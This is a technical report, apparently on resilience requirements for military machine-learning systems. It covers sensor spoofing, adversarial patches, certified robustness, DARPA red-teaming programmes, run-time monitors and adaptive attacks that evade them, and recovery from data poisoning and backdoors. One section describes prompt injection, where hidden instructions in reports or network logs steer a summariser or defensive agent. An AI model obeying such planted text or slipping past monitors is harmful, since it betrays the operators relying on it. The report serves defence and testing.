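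An attacker can hide an object from a vehicle's sensors without using a laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a mirror of 60 by 40 centimetres hid a traffic cone four metres in front of a parked vehicle. A requirement that limits only the attacker's laser power would not cover this attack.

Robots also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports large position errors in nearly 100 percent of real-world trials against three matching algorithms. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), simulations suggested that adding false points would work better than removing real ones, but experiments with a real vehicle showed the reverse. A tester who relied on the simulations would have prepared for the less effective attack.

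A sponsor can directly limit the error in satellite navigation, for example by requiring that "under a counterfeit signal, the drone's estimate of its position shall drift by no more than 100 metres in ten minutes." A drone could meet this requirement by comparing several sensors, though an attacker may deceive more than one of them.

The harm false readings do depends on the rest of the system. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how an error spreads from the sensor to the steering. Removing an object from the lidar data leads to a collision only under certain conditions, such as when the vehicle relies mostly on lidar, the object is close and the attack is sustained.

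### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection is the equivalent attack on a language model that summarises incoming reports, and it is more dangerous when the model is an agent that can act on what it reads. The US Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read data from the service's network sensors and take defensive action automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) reports an Army official's concern that vulnerable agents would leave the service more exposed. Network logs often contain text chosen by outsiders, such as file names, so an intruder might be able to get instructions to such an agent without breaking into it.

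For attacks through documents, the attack condition should state how many documents the adversary can write, how long they can be, and how many attempts the adversary gets, instead of distance and power. Repeated attempts can make even an unreliable attack likely to succeed. If a hidden instruction works 1 percent of the time and attempts are independent, an adversary who sends 300 reports has a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

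Some of these requirements can be absolute. A developer can meet the requirement "No text in a report shall cause the summariser to send data outside the headquarters network" by using ordinary software to ensure that the model has no way to send anything. CSA-05 already requires this separation of functions, and a tester can check it without knowing much about language models. A Griffin agent must be able to act, but ordinary software could still stop it from blocking more than, say, five connections an hour without a person's approval.

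The content of the summary is harder to protect. If a hidden instruction makes the model leave out an enemy convoy, the model has still acted within its permissions, because its job is to choose what to include. The sponsor therefore needs a measured threshold, for example that at most 10 of 1,000 reports with hidden instructions cause the summary to omit an urgent item.

### Measured and certified robustness

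A developer can support a claim of robustness by attacking the model and measuring how often it is still right. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74 percent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs, with each colour value allowed to change by about 3 percent of its range. The same model scored about 94 percent on unaltered photographs, where the best ordinary models score above 99 percent, so robustness lowered ordinary accuracy by around five points. The attack still caused errors on about a fifth of the photographs that the model otherwise got right. A stronger attack could lower the 74 percent figure further, and later attacks have broken many published defences.

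The alternative is certified robustness, a proof that no change below a given size can alter the answer. The best-known method for large image models is randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer can't change as long as the total change to the photograph is smaller than

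$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A noisy copy gets the most common answer with probability at least $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability at most $p_B$. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values.

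Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$,

$$R \approx \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

That is a very small change. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over the image shifts each colour value by less than half a step on the 255-step scale of a typical image file. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, which is already outside the radius, and a sheet on a car roof changes the image far more than that.

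The radius also doesn't cover changes in meaning or viewpoint. A truck that turns sideways or gets a coat of snow is still the same truck, but nearly every pixel changes. In text, adding the word "not" is a small edit that reverses a report. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it was right.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy and takes a lot of computation. With $\sigma = 0.5$, Cohen and colleagues' model was right on 57 percent of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, compared with about 76 percent for an ordinary model of the same design. It was both right and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 46 percent. Carlini and colleagues raised this certified figure to 71 percent in 2022 by removing the noise before classifying. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each answer, which would take about 17 minutes if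 the model needed a hundredth of a second per copy.

Other proofs do deal with patches. Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser (2022) covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the classifier's answers agree. On ImageNet, it certified 62 percent of answers against a square patch placed anywhere in the photograph and taking up no more than 2 percent of the pixels. This is closer to what a sponsor needs, but it applies to classifying a whole photograph, which is a different task from finding small trucks in a large scene.

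A sponsor can reasonably require certification where an attacker would have to alter the digital image, for instance on the link between a camera and its computer. For attacks on the physical scene, usually only measured robustness is available.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on these attacks. In 2019 it announced GARD, which aimed to develop a theory of why learned systems are vulnerable, create defences that work against broad categories of attack, and test those defences in realistic scenarios. DARPA (2019) illustrated the danger with a stop sign that a model misread as a 45 mph speed limit.

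The GARD programme published material that is mostly useful for testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a dataset for studying physical patches, and training material for people who evaluate defences. The toolbox existed before the programme, which developed it further. A sponsor can name these tools in a verification plan, but none of them is a finished defence that can be put into a product.

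SABER began in 2025 and concentrates on attacking complete systems. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risk to AI on the battlefield was largely unknown. Bastian (2025) presented the plan to potential contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The plan is to form a red team (a group that plays the attacker) and let it combine physical tricks, hacking and electronic warfare. The team would spend nine months on a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine on a drone.

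Bastian's score for the red team is

$$R_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

For the ground vehicle, $P$ is its average speed under attack divided by its normal average speed. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each scaled for comparison, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. If the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the attack slows it to 8 km/h, $P$ is 0.4. The team scores higher if it slows the vehicle more, or if it prepares an equally effective attack faster or more cheaply.

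A sponsor could use $P$ directly and require the vehicle to keep at least 70 percent of its normal speed under attack, which measures how well the mission goes rather than how well the image recogniser performs. The time and cost of mounting the attack are also worth recording, because an attack that takes an afternoon is a much bigger problem than one that takes a laboratory a year.

Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million SABER contract for physical attacks and field tests. The public material so far seems to consist of plans and contract awards, so sponsors can't yet base thresholds on SABER's results.

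### Bounding the attacker

Any system fails if there are no limits on what the attacker may do. For example, a tarpaulin over the whole truck defeats every camera. A threshold for sensor attacks therefore has to specify limits on the attacker, and the experiments suggest which limits matter.

| What to bound | Invented limit | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One square metre of printed material per vehicle | Woo and Lee's roof sheet was this size, roughly an eighth of a car seen from above |
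| Distance | Camera 40 to 60 metres away | A patch that works close up may not work from a drone |
| Power or effect | Lidar loses all points in a sector 20 degrees wide | Lasers and mirrors can both remove points |
| Knowledge | Attacker has the weights and knows the defence | Wang and colleagues' attackers had neither, and mostly failed |
| Effort | Five specialists for three months | More time allows more attempts |

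Lidar requirements are better if they bound an attack's effect on the sensor rather than the attacker's equipment. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated lidar attacks, describes their strength by the number and position of false points and by the width of the sector from which real points disappear. A requirement in these terms covers any device that has the same effect, whether it is a laser, a mirror or something not yet built.

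A system is best tested against attackers with different levels of knowledge about it. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the system, to show how much access matters. If the vehicle finder detects 80 percent of trucks when the attacker lacks the weights and 20 percent when the attacker has them, the sponsor learns how much the mission depends on keeping the weights secret.

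With these limits, the requirement for the vehicle finder might read: "When the attacker knows the weights and the defence, and may attach up to one square metre of printed material to each vehicle, the system shall find at least 70 percent of vehicles from 40 to 60 metres, in sun and in shade." A test team can check this by printing the material and attaching it to trucks. Woo and Lee's results suggest that an undefended detector would fail badly, and a defended one might too. If the defended detector failed, the sponsor would know before buying that the mission needs a different sensor or a person watching the screen.

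The obvious objection is that enemies will ignore the limit. If the requirement allows one square metre, they will use two, or paint the whole truck.

But armour has the same problem, and armies specify it anyway. NATO's standard for armoured vehicles, STANAG 4569, defines protection levels by the type of round, its speed and its distance. Level 4 includes a 14.5 mm heavy machine-gun round fired from 200 metres. An enemy may come closer than that, but a stated limit lets manufacturers build to a common target, testers reach the same verdict and commanders know where the protection ends.

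This answers the objection only in part. Armour that stops a heavy round will generally stop a lighter one too, but a detector that withstands one kind of patch may still fail against stripes that cover the same area. An enemy can also exceed the detector's limit more easily, because repainting a truck takes a day, whereas designing and producing a bigger weapon to defeat better armour takes years.

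The sponsor should therefore have the system tested against several kinds of attack within the same limits, including crude ones such as tyres and stripes. The limits also need to be updated when the enemy changes its methods. Under CSA-10, a sponsor could give the support team 14 days from the first sighting of a new paint scheme to collect images, retrain the model and test it again. Humphreys's estimate of thousands of images suggests that this will be hard if only a few trucks have the new scheme, although the team could paint some trucks itself.

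## Can a learned system detect an attack and keep doing its job?

A vehicle finder that meets its threshold for printed patches may still miss 30 percent of the vehicles, and the threshold may not cover repainted trucks. Three attributes deal with attacks that get through. CSA-07 covers detecting them, and CSA-08 covers keeping the mission going. CSA-05, which the Joint Staff counts as prevention, stops damage in one part of the system from spreading to the rest.

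Checking a system against the CSA-07 baseline of version numbers reveals a swapped program and, if the baseline includes signed weights, an altered model. It can't reveal a backdoor already in the model when the sponsor approved it, or an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the object being observed, such as a truck, so every file still matches.

Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues argue in *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that analysts can detect attacks on an AI system only by noticing incorrect behaviour, not by examining its parameters and code. This is right for evasion but too strong for backdoors, which scanners sometimes find before the system is accepted.

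### What a run-time monitor checks

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks a learned component during operation and accepts or rejects each answer. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three groups by what they look for. The first group checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, such as a permitted altitude. The second, out-of-distribution detection, looks for inputs that differ from the training data. The third examines the model's internal values or its answers for signs of error.

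The simplest check of the third kind rejects any answer in which the model has low confidence. According to *TRIM* (2026), this isn't enough for lidar-based detectors, because they can be confident and wrong, and when they miss an object, there may be no detection whose confidence the monitor could check.

Other monitors check for contradictions. A truck that disappears from one video frame and returns in the next probably didn't leave the road. If the camera shows an empty road and a thermal sensor shows a hot engine, one of them is wrong. The disagreement alone doesn't show which. A truck that has been parked overnight may also make the two sensors disagree without any attack.

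Out-of-distribution detection is designed to flag strange inputs, but attackers often make small changes that leave an image looking normal. Dario and colleagues therefore group such attacks with errors on familiar-looking data. An attack that uses a printed sheet on a truck's roof is easier to see, but it would hardly change the reading of a monitor that measures the brightness of the whole photograph.

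### Measured detection and false alarms

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. One monitor compared the aircraft's position and tilt with those of a normal approach. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The last monitor had recorded the ranges of the model's internal values for correct detections in training, and rejected answers whose values fell outside those ranges.

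| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected (% of all images) | Right answers rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All of them | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, is discouraging. Together, the monitors rejected 41 percent of the images and caught 48 percent of the errors. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41 percent. Dario and colleagues deliberately used a simple out-of-distribution check, and better ones may catch more, but they conclude that such monitors still reject too many good answers for safety-critical use.

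The tests also included images degraded with blur, fog and noise. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected nearly every noisy image, including those the model still got right. The monitor of internal values missed most of the errors. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6 percent of images, and this monitor caught errors on only 4.7 percent of all images. It relies on values inside the model, which the noise had also disturbed.

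Developers can do much better by training a monitor on the model's own mistakes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) introduces a monitor that predicts when a detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal values with a second, general-purpose vision model's description of the same photograph. The monitor turns each into a list of 64 numbers, treats the lists as directions in space and measures the angle between them. It is trained to make the angle small when the detector has found everyone, so a wide angle triggers an alarm.

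On 2,693 ordinary photographs, this monitor had a 93 percent chance of ranking a random photograph in which the detector missed a person as more suspicious than a random one in which it missed nobody. Three conventional out-of-distribution methods scored between 52 and 54 percent, close to guessing, because the photographs with missed people contained nothing unfamiliar.

With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the accepted photographs. Without a monitor it found 64.3 percent. The monitor improved this figure only by rejecting difficult photographs. In rain, snow and fog the gain was smaller, from 66.1 to 71.4 percent. The test did not include attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an attack designed to fool both models could evade the monitor.

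### When the attacker knows the monitor

A monitor that detects known adversarial patches may miss one designed to evade it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) finds that such adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences, though results vary a lot. Attackers easily bypassed SAC, while PAD remained largely unaffected. The more robust defences either use complex or random processing, which makes it hard to design an attack against them, or look for properties that all effective patches share. An attacker who removes those properties to avoid detection also makes the patch less effective.

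*SpaNN* (2025) reports a similar test of its patch detector. The attacker had access to the detection algorithm and designed patches to fool the object detector while evading SpaNN. SpaNN still caught more of these patches than rival defences did, even though the patches weren't designed to evade the rivals. This is encouraging, but the test used only single patches and one set of photographs.

A sponsor who writes a detection requirement should therefore state that the attacker knows how the monitor works. Otherwise, the developer can pass the test with a monitor that recognises patches the attacker has no reason to use again.

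### One day of alarms

Like a backdoor scanner, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the vehicle finder processes 10,000 photographs a day, and 10 of them contain a truck with an effective patch. The monitor catches 90 percent of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other photographs. The operator then gets 9 real alarms and about 500 false ones. If $b$ is the share of photographs with an attack, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

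$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.0009}{0.0009 + 0.04995} \approx 1.8\%$$

Over a ten-hour shift, that is one alarm every 71 seconds, and fewer than one in fifty would be real. Most operators would soon stop checking them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent, less than a fiftieth of the rate used in Zimmermann and colleagues' test.

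One remedy is to raise an alarm only after three suspicious photographs in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent, false alarms would drop to about one a day, and the monitor would still catch 73 percent of attacks that stay in view for three photographs. But the errors aren't independent, since the same glare or odd-looking roof will usually appear in all three. It may work better for the drone to circle back after a suspicious photograph and take another from a different angle. A false alarm then uses some fuel and delays the drone by a minute, and the operator hears only about the cases that remain suspicious.

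Neither the CSA-07 wording from Joint Staff J6 nor its notes for sponsors mention false alarms, so a system that raised an alarm on every photograph could meet the requirement. A better requirement, using invented figures, would be: "When the attacker knows how the monitor works, the system shall flag at least 80 percent of the passes in which it misses a vehicle, within two seconds, and shall raise no more than ten false alarms a day." A developer might not be able to meet this version, based on the evidence so far.

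### A system that works but gives wrong answers

In its advice on finding the functions a mission depends on, the Joint Staff guide assumes that cyber functions either work or fail. The guide says the sponsor has to choose which functions must survive an attack because nobody can keep them all running. The assumption is a fair simplification for ordinary software. A supply server either delivers a request or doesn't, although the guide's list of anomalies includes slow processing, which is a gradual decline.

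A learned component can fail on some inputs while working normally on the rest. Suppose 1,000 vehicles drive past the finder, and 50 of them are missile launchers carrying an effective patch. The finder detects 94 percent of the ordinary vehicles, as usual, but only 20 percent of the launchers. Overall it finds 903 of the 1,000, or about 90 percent. An analyst who saw the figure drop from 94 to 90 percent might blame the weather, even though the system had missed 40 of the 50 launchers, the vehicles that mattered most.

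In the field, the analyst wouldn't see that drop, because nobody would know how many vehicles were really there. The system could correctly report that its camera was on, its processor was cool and it was analysing every frame on time, even while the launchers drove past undetected.

For CSA-05, Joint Staff J6 suggests measuring availability by up-time and down-time. By that measure, a vehicle finder that runs all day is 100 percent available, whatever it misses. The sponsor should instead set a minimum for every group of inputs that matters to the mission:

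$$\min_{g}\; a_g \ge T$$

Here $a_g$ is the share of vehicles in group $g$ that the system finds, and $T$ is the threshold. If $T$ is 70 percent, the finder in the example fails because it finds too few of the launchers, despite its overall score of 90 percent. The groups could include vehicles with patches, vehicles in shade and each important type of vehicle.

Checking whether the model still works during operations requires some inputs with known answers. The system could regularly run stored test photographs through the model, which would reveal damaged weights or a faulty processor. It wouldn't reveal an enemy's new paint scheme, because the stored photographs don't contain it. A unit could also drive a few of its own trucks, painted like the enemy's, past its drone. This costs more, but it tests the whole system from the camera onwards against the attack the unit faces.

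### Handing over to something simpler

CSA-08 requires a system to preserve enough function to complete its mission or return. Run-time assurance is one way for a learned system to do this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software that can step in and guide the system to a safe condition. A simple monitor watches for danger and hands control to a simpler fallback function when the learned component can no longer be trusted. Engineers need to thoroughly verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which is far easier than verifying a large neural network.

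The best-known example in service, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, guards against human error. The Air Force began fielding it on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If the pilot is about to hit the ground, perhaps after losing consciousness in a tight turn, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The designers ranked not impeding the pilot above avoiding collisions, because pilots tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them.

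The same approach would work if a learned system flew the aircraft, since the monitor only checks where the aircraft is going. Vehicle detection is harder to monitor. If a short, verified program could tell whether a photograph contains a truck, nobody would need the learned model. Dario and colleagues likewise find no straightforward alternative to neural networks for computer vision. A wrapper can keep the drone inside its permitted area or require a person to confirm a strike, but it can't detect a truck that the model missed. The guidebook also lists drawbacks, including more computing, more verification work and the difficulty of defining the boundary between safe and unsafe.

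Handing over too often can do more harm than the attacks. Suppose the fallback is an operator watching the video, who finds 60 percent of vehicles whether or not they carry patches. The learned finder detects $q_N = 94$ percent normally and $q_A = 20$ percent under attack. If $q_F$ is the fallback's 60 percent, and $b$, $d$ and $f$ now refer to passes over a vehicle, switching raises the average number of vehicles found only if

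$$b\,d\,(q_F - q_A) > (1-b)\,f\,(q_N - q_F)$$

The left side is what the system gains by switching during attacks, and the right side is what it loses through false alarms. If 5 percent of passes involve an attack and the monitor catches 90 percent of those, the two sides are equal at a false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent. The three runway monitors together rejected 39 percent of the correct answers. At that rate, the system would find about 80 percent of vehicles with a monitor, compared with 90 percent without one.

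Detection under attack matters as well as the average, and switching raises it from 20 to 56 percent. If attacks affected 30 percent of passes, the break-even false-alarm rate would be about 45 percent, so even the runway monitors' rate would be acceptable. The right setting therefore depends on how often the enemy attacks, and a commander should be able to change it during a campaign. An enemy who learns what triggers the monitor can force a handover, so the fallback has to be good enough for long periods of use.

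Moskalenko and colleagues recommend preparing an ordered set of less capable modes in advance, which engineers call graceful degradation. The drone could first ask an operator to check the learned finder's reports, then leave all detection to the operator, and return to base if it loses both the finder and the video link. The requirement should specify how quickly each change happens and when the finder may take over again. Otherwise the drone could switch back and forth every few seconds.

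CSA-08 also lets the mission commander disconnect subsystems, but only non-critical ones. The vehicle finder is critical for this mission, so the sponsor should add that the commander can switch it off and use the fallback even if no monitor has raised an alarm.

All this depends on the separation that CSA-05 requires. An intruder who controls the learned finder's computer must not be able to change the monitor or block the switch. If the finder and the monitor use the same camera, one patch could deceive both, even if they run on separate computers. Where the monitor or fallback is also learned, the sponsor should also require that its sensors and training data be separate from the finder's.

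### Three detectors and a vote

Another way to keep working is to run several detectors and accept the majority's answer. If an attack fools each of three detectors 10 percent of the time, the vote is wrong only when at least two fail together. If their failures are independent, this happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

That is 2.8 percent, a large improvement on 10 percent. But suppose half of each detector's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three at once. Then the shared cause accounts for 5 percentage points, each detector also fails separately about 5 percent of the time, and

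$$0.05 + 3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.057$$

The error rate is about 5.7 percent, twice as high as with independent failures. If the detectors share all their failures, it is 10 percent, and the second and third detectors add nothing.

An attack on one model often works on another because models trained on similar data learn similar patterns. Some of these patterns, called non-robust features, help identify vehicles in the training photographs but are easy to disturb, such as a fine texture that a person would not notice. Moskalenko and colleagues explain that such features are more likely when inputs have many dimensions, as photographs do, and that they help attacks transfer between systems. Two companies that train on the same public photographs may therefore build detectors with the same weakness, even if they share no code.

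An attacker can defeat a majority vote among three detectors with a patch designed for only one of them. Suppose the patch fools that detector 90 percent of the time and each of the other two 50 percent of the time. If the three outcomes are otherwise independent, the vote fails 70 percent of the time. A patch designed for one model may not fool another, as the mostly unsuccessful attacks on commercial cars showed, but an attacker who knows all three models can design a patch against all of them together.

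Differently built models can share a weakness, so the Joint Staff's warning that one exploit can disable every system with the same configuration is too narrow for learned systems. Ordinary software has a milder form of the problem. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain.

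Using different kinds of sensor probably helps more than using different models. To hide from both a camera and a thermal sensor, a truck needs a pattern that fools the camera and some way to mask its heat. The thermal sensor adds weight and cost, though, and is less useful if the truck's engine is cold.

The system's error rates also depend on how it combines the detectors' answers. If it reports a vehicle whenever any of the three detectors finds one, it misses a vehicle only when all three fail. That still happens about 5 percent of the time when half the failures are shared. But if each detector independently reports a vehicle in 1 percent of photographs without vehicles, the system does so in about 3 percent.

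A sponsor shouldn't require "three independent detectors", because detectors from three suppliers can still miss the same vehicles. The requirement can instead limit how many vehicles the combination misses: "When the attacker knows all three detectors and the voting rule, and may attach up to one square metre of printed material to each vehicle, the vote shall miss no more than 30 percent of vehicles." Extra detectors then help the developer meet the requirement only if they miss different vehicles.

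## What does recovery mean for a compromised model?

Operators normally recover a system by restoring it from a clean copy, but if a model learned its flaw in training, every copy has the flaw. Under CSA-09, as Joint Staff J6 words it, a system should be restored, at least in part, to "a known good configuration from a trusted source" between missions or within a set number of hours. If an intruder alters the software on a supply server, its operators can reinstall the version that the developer signed. But if the vehicle finder learned from poisoned photographs to overlook trucks with a certain mark on the roof, the weights that the developer signed already contain the backdoor, and reinstalling them won't remove it.

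The known good condition of a model should include its weights, the signed list of its training records, the name of any model it was built on, and its test results, not just a signed file. Even this is provisional, because someone may later find poisoned data in the training records.

The deadline also needs rewording. CSA-09 counts the hours "after a cyber-event", but a poisoning may have happened months before anyone notices. The sponsor should count from when someone reports the flaw, and cover the time before that with a separate detection requirement.

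### Four ways to get a usable model back

The times below are rough estimates for the vehicle finder, which is a small model.

| Route | Time | Cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload signed weights | Minutes | Almost nothing | Strong for changes made after signing; no help with flaws learned before |
| Roll back to an earlier checkpoint | Minutes, once the team knows when the poisoning began | Storage, and the loss of later training | Strong if the checkpoint is older than the poisoning |
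| Retrain on cleaned data | Days | A full training run | Good if the team finds all the poison; poor if it misses a fifth |
| Remove the learned behaviour | Hours | Up to a tenth of a training run in the main tests | Mixed, and hard to confirm if nobody knows the trigger |

Reloading is the right response to tampering and memory faults, and CSA-09 suits it well because a sponsor can require a drone to reload its signed weights within five minutes and a tester can time the reload.

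### How long to keep old checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in its training. Suppose the vehicle finder's team retrains it every week on new photographs, saves a checkpoint each time and keeps the last eight. Poisoned photographs enter the training set in week 1, and analysts discover them in week 11. By then the team has only the checkpoints from weeks 4 to 11, all trained on the poisoned photographs. It deleted the last clean checkpoint, from week 0, in week 8.

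To be sure of having a clean checkpoint, the team has to keep each one for at least

$$R \ge D + V + s$$

$D$ is the time from poisoning to discovery, $V$ is the time needed to work out when the poison entered, and $s$ is the interval between checkpoints. If $D$ is ten weeks, $V$ is two weeks and $s$ is one week, the team needs 13 weeks of checkpoints.

But the attacker has a lot of control over $D$. A backdoor may go unnoticed until someone uses the trigger, which could be on the first day of a war three years later. The safest choice is to keep checkpoints until the system is retired. For the vehicle finder, ten years of weekly 100-megabyte checkpoints take up only 52 gigabytes. A one-terabyte model would need 52 terabytes a year, so its owner might keep weekly checkpoints for one year and quarterly ones after that. Each checkpoint is also another copy that a thief could steal, so it needs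 the same protection as the weights in service.

The team also has to keep its data records. If analysts identify a poisoned photograph, they can search the signed lists for the week in which it first appeared. Without the lists, they have to test the checkpoints themselves, which works only if they know the trigger. (In that case ten tests are enough for ten years of weekly checkpoints, because each test halves the range.)

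A requirement might read: "The programme shall keep weekly checkpoints for one year and quarterly checkpoints after that, with all training records and signed lists, until the system is retired. Within 24 hours of a report of a poisoned record, it shall load the latest stored checkpoint that was not trained on that record." A tester can pick a record from three years ago, report it as poisoned and time the response.

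Rolling back to the week 0 finder loses any training on the paint schemes that the enemy has introduced since then. The team can retrain it on the later photographs, leaving out the poisoned ones. This is quicker than training a new finder from scratch. Neither step helps if the poison was in a pre-trained model that the team bought, because all of the team's own checkpoints were built on that model.

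### Retraining on cleaned data

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned records removes their influence completely, provided the team has found them all. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tested what happens when some are missed. They manipulated 1 percent of the training photographs, for example by adding a small white patch and changing the label. Even when the developers had identified 80 percent of the manipulated photographs, retraining without those did not remove the effect. In a set of 50,000, that means finding 400 of the 500 manipulated photographs, and the remaining 100 were enough to teach the new model the same flaw.

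A requirement to "remove at least 80 percent of poisoned records" would therefore be worthless. As with prevention, what matters is how many poisoned records are left, which the team usually can't know.

Tracing methods may help find the training examples that caused a model to misbehave. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes one that can work from a single input on which the model misbehaves. It needs the original training data, which is another reason to keep the records.

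Cleaning the data can itself do damage. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can add records that do almost no harm until someone deletes some of them, at which point the rest take effect. According to *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021), developers mostly can't estimate how cleaning will affect a complex model. Retraining also produces a new model, so test results from the old one no longer apply.

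The cost of retraining depends on the size of the model. A team could retrain a small vehicle-detection model every month if it had to. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the computing cost of a single training run for a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, so no brigade will retrain one to fix a report summariser that behaves oddly.

### Removing the behaviour without retraining

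Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular training records without retraining the model from scratch. Much of the research is motivated by privacy laws that let people ask a company to delete their data.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They poisoned 1.5 to 2.5 percent of the training data for two models, a small image classifier and a 355-million-weight language model that judged film reviews. They then gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10 percent of the computing used in the original training. No method removed every kind of poison, and none consistently matched retraining.

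The simplest method was to continue training on the clean data. When 1,250 poisoned photographs had cut the classifier's accuracy to 69.6 percent, this method raised it to 86.7 percent, close to the 89.2 percent of a retrained model. But it typically failed against targeted poisoning, which changes the answer for only a few chosen inputs, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the model was repaired. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the poisoned examples wrong, left the same classifier no more accurate than guessing in the accuracy test. It weakened targeted poisoning in the classifier but not in the language model.

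Pawelczyk and colleagues also added faint noise to some training examples, which did not harm the model but left a trace they could look for later. The traces showed that none of the methods had fully removed the influence of those examples, although a standard privacy test suggested that most had worked.

Two explanations have been proposed for why retraining on clean data can fail to repair a poisoned model, but they have been checked only on much simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the retraining budget allows. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data doesn't move the weights back.

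Some methods do work against some attacks. Goel and colleagues tried one that weakens the weights most closely tied to the known bad examples. It removed the white-patch backdoor even when they had identified only a tenth of the poisoned photographs, but it noticeably lowered the model's general accuracy. It failed completely when the attacker instead swapped labels between two classes. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined the method and cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68 to 1.41 percent. The original version was among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so its success probably depends on how crude the poison is.

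Gradient ascent has a further defect, which Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, call trigger shifting. Suppose a backdoored model gives a marked missile launcher a 90 percent probability of being a civilian lorry, 7 percent of being a tractor and 3 percent of being a launcher. Each step of gradient ascent lowers the score for "lorry" and raises the other scores in proportion to their probabilities:

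$$\Delta z_k \propto p_k \qquad (k \ne \text{lorry})$$

Here $z_k$ is the model's score for class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. "Tractor" gains more than twice as much as "launcher", so the repaired model may call the launcher a tractor. The usual measure of success is the share of marked launchers that the model still calls lorries. That share drops to zero even though the launcher still goes undetected. A sponsor should therefore require correct answers on inputs with the trigger, not just the absence of the attacker's original answer.

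Chapagain and colleagues instead trained the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. This reduced the shifting, but the defender must know the trigger or be able to reconstruct it.

### When nobody knows the trigger

Two recent projects tried to remove unknown backdoors by unlearning known ones. The defender plants a backdoor, trains the model to ignore it, and hopes that any others disappear too.

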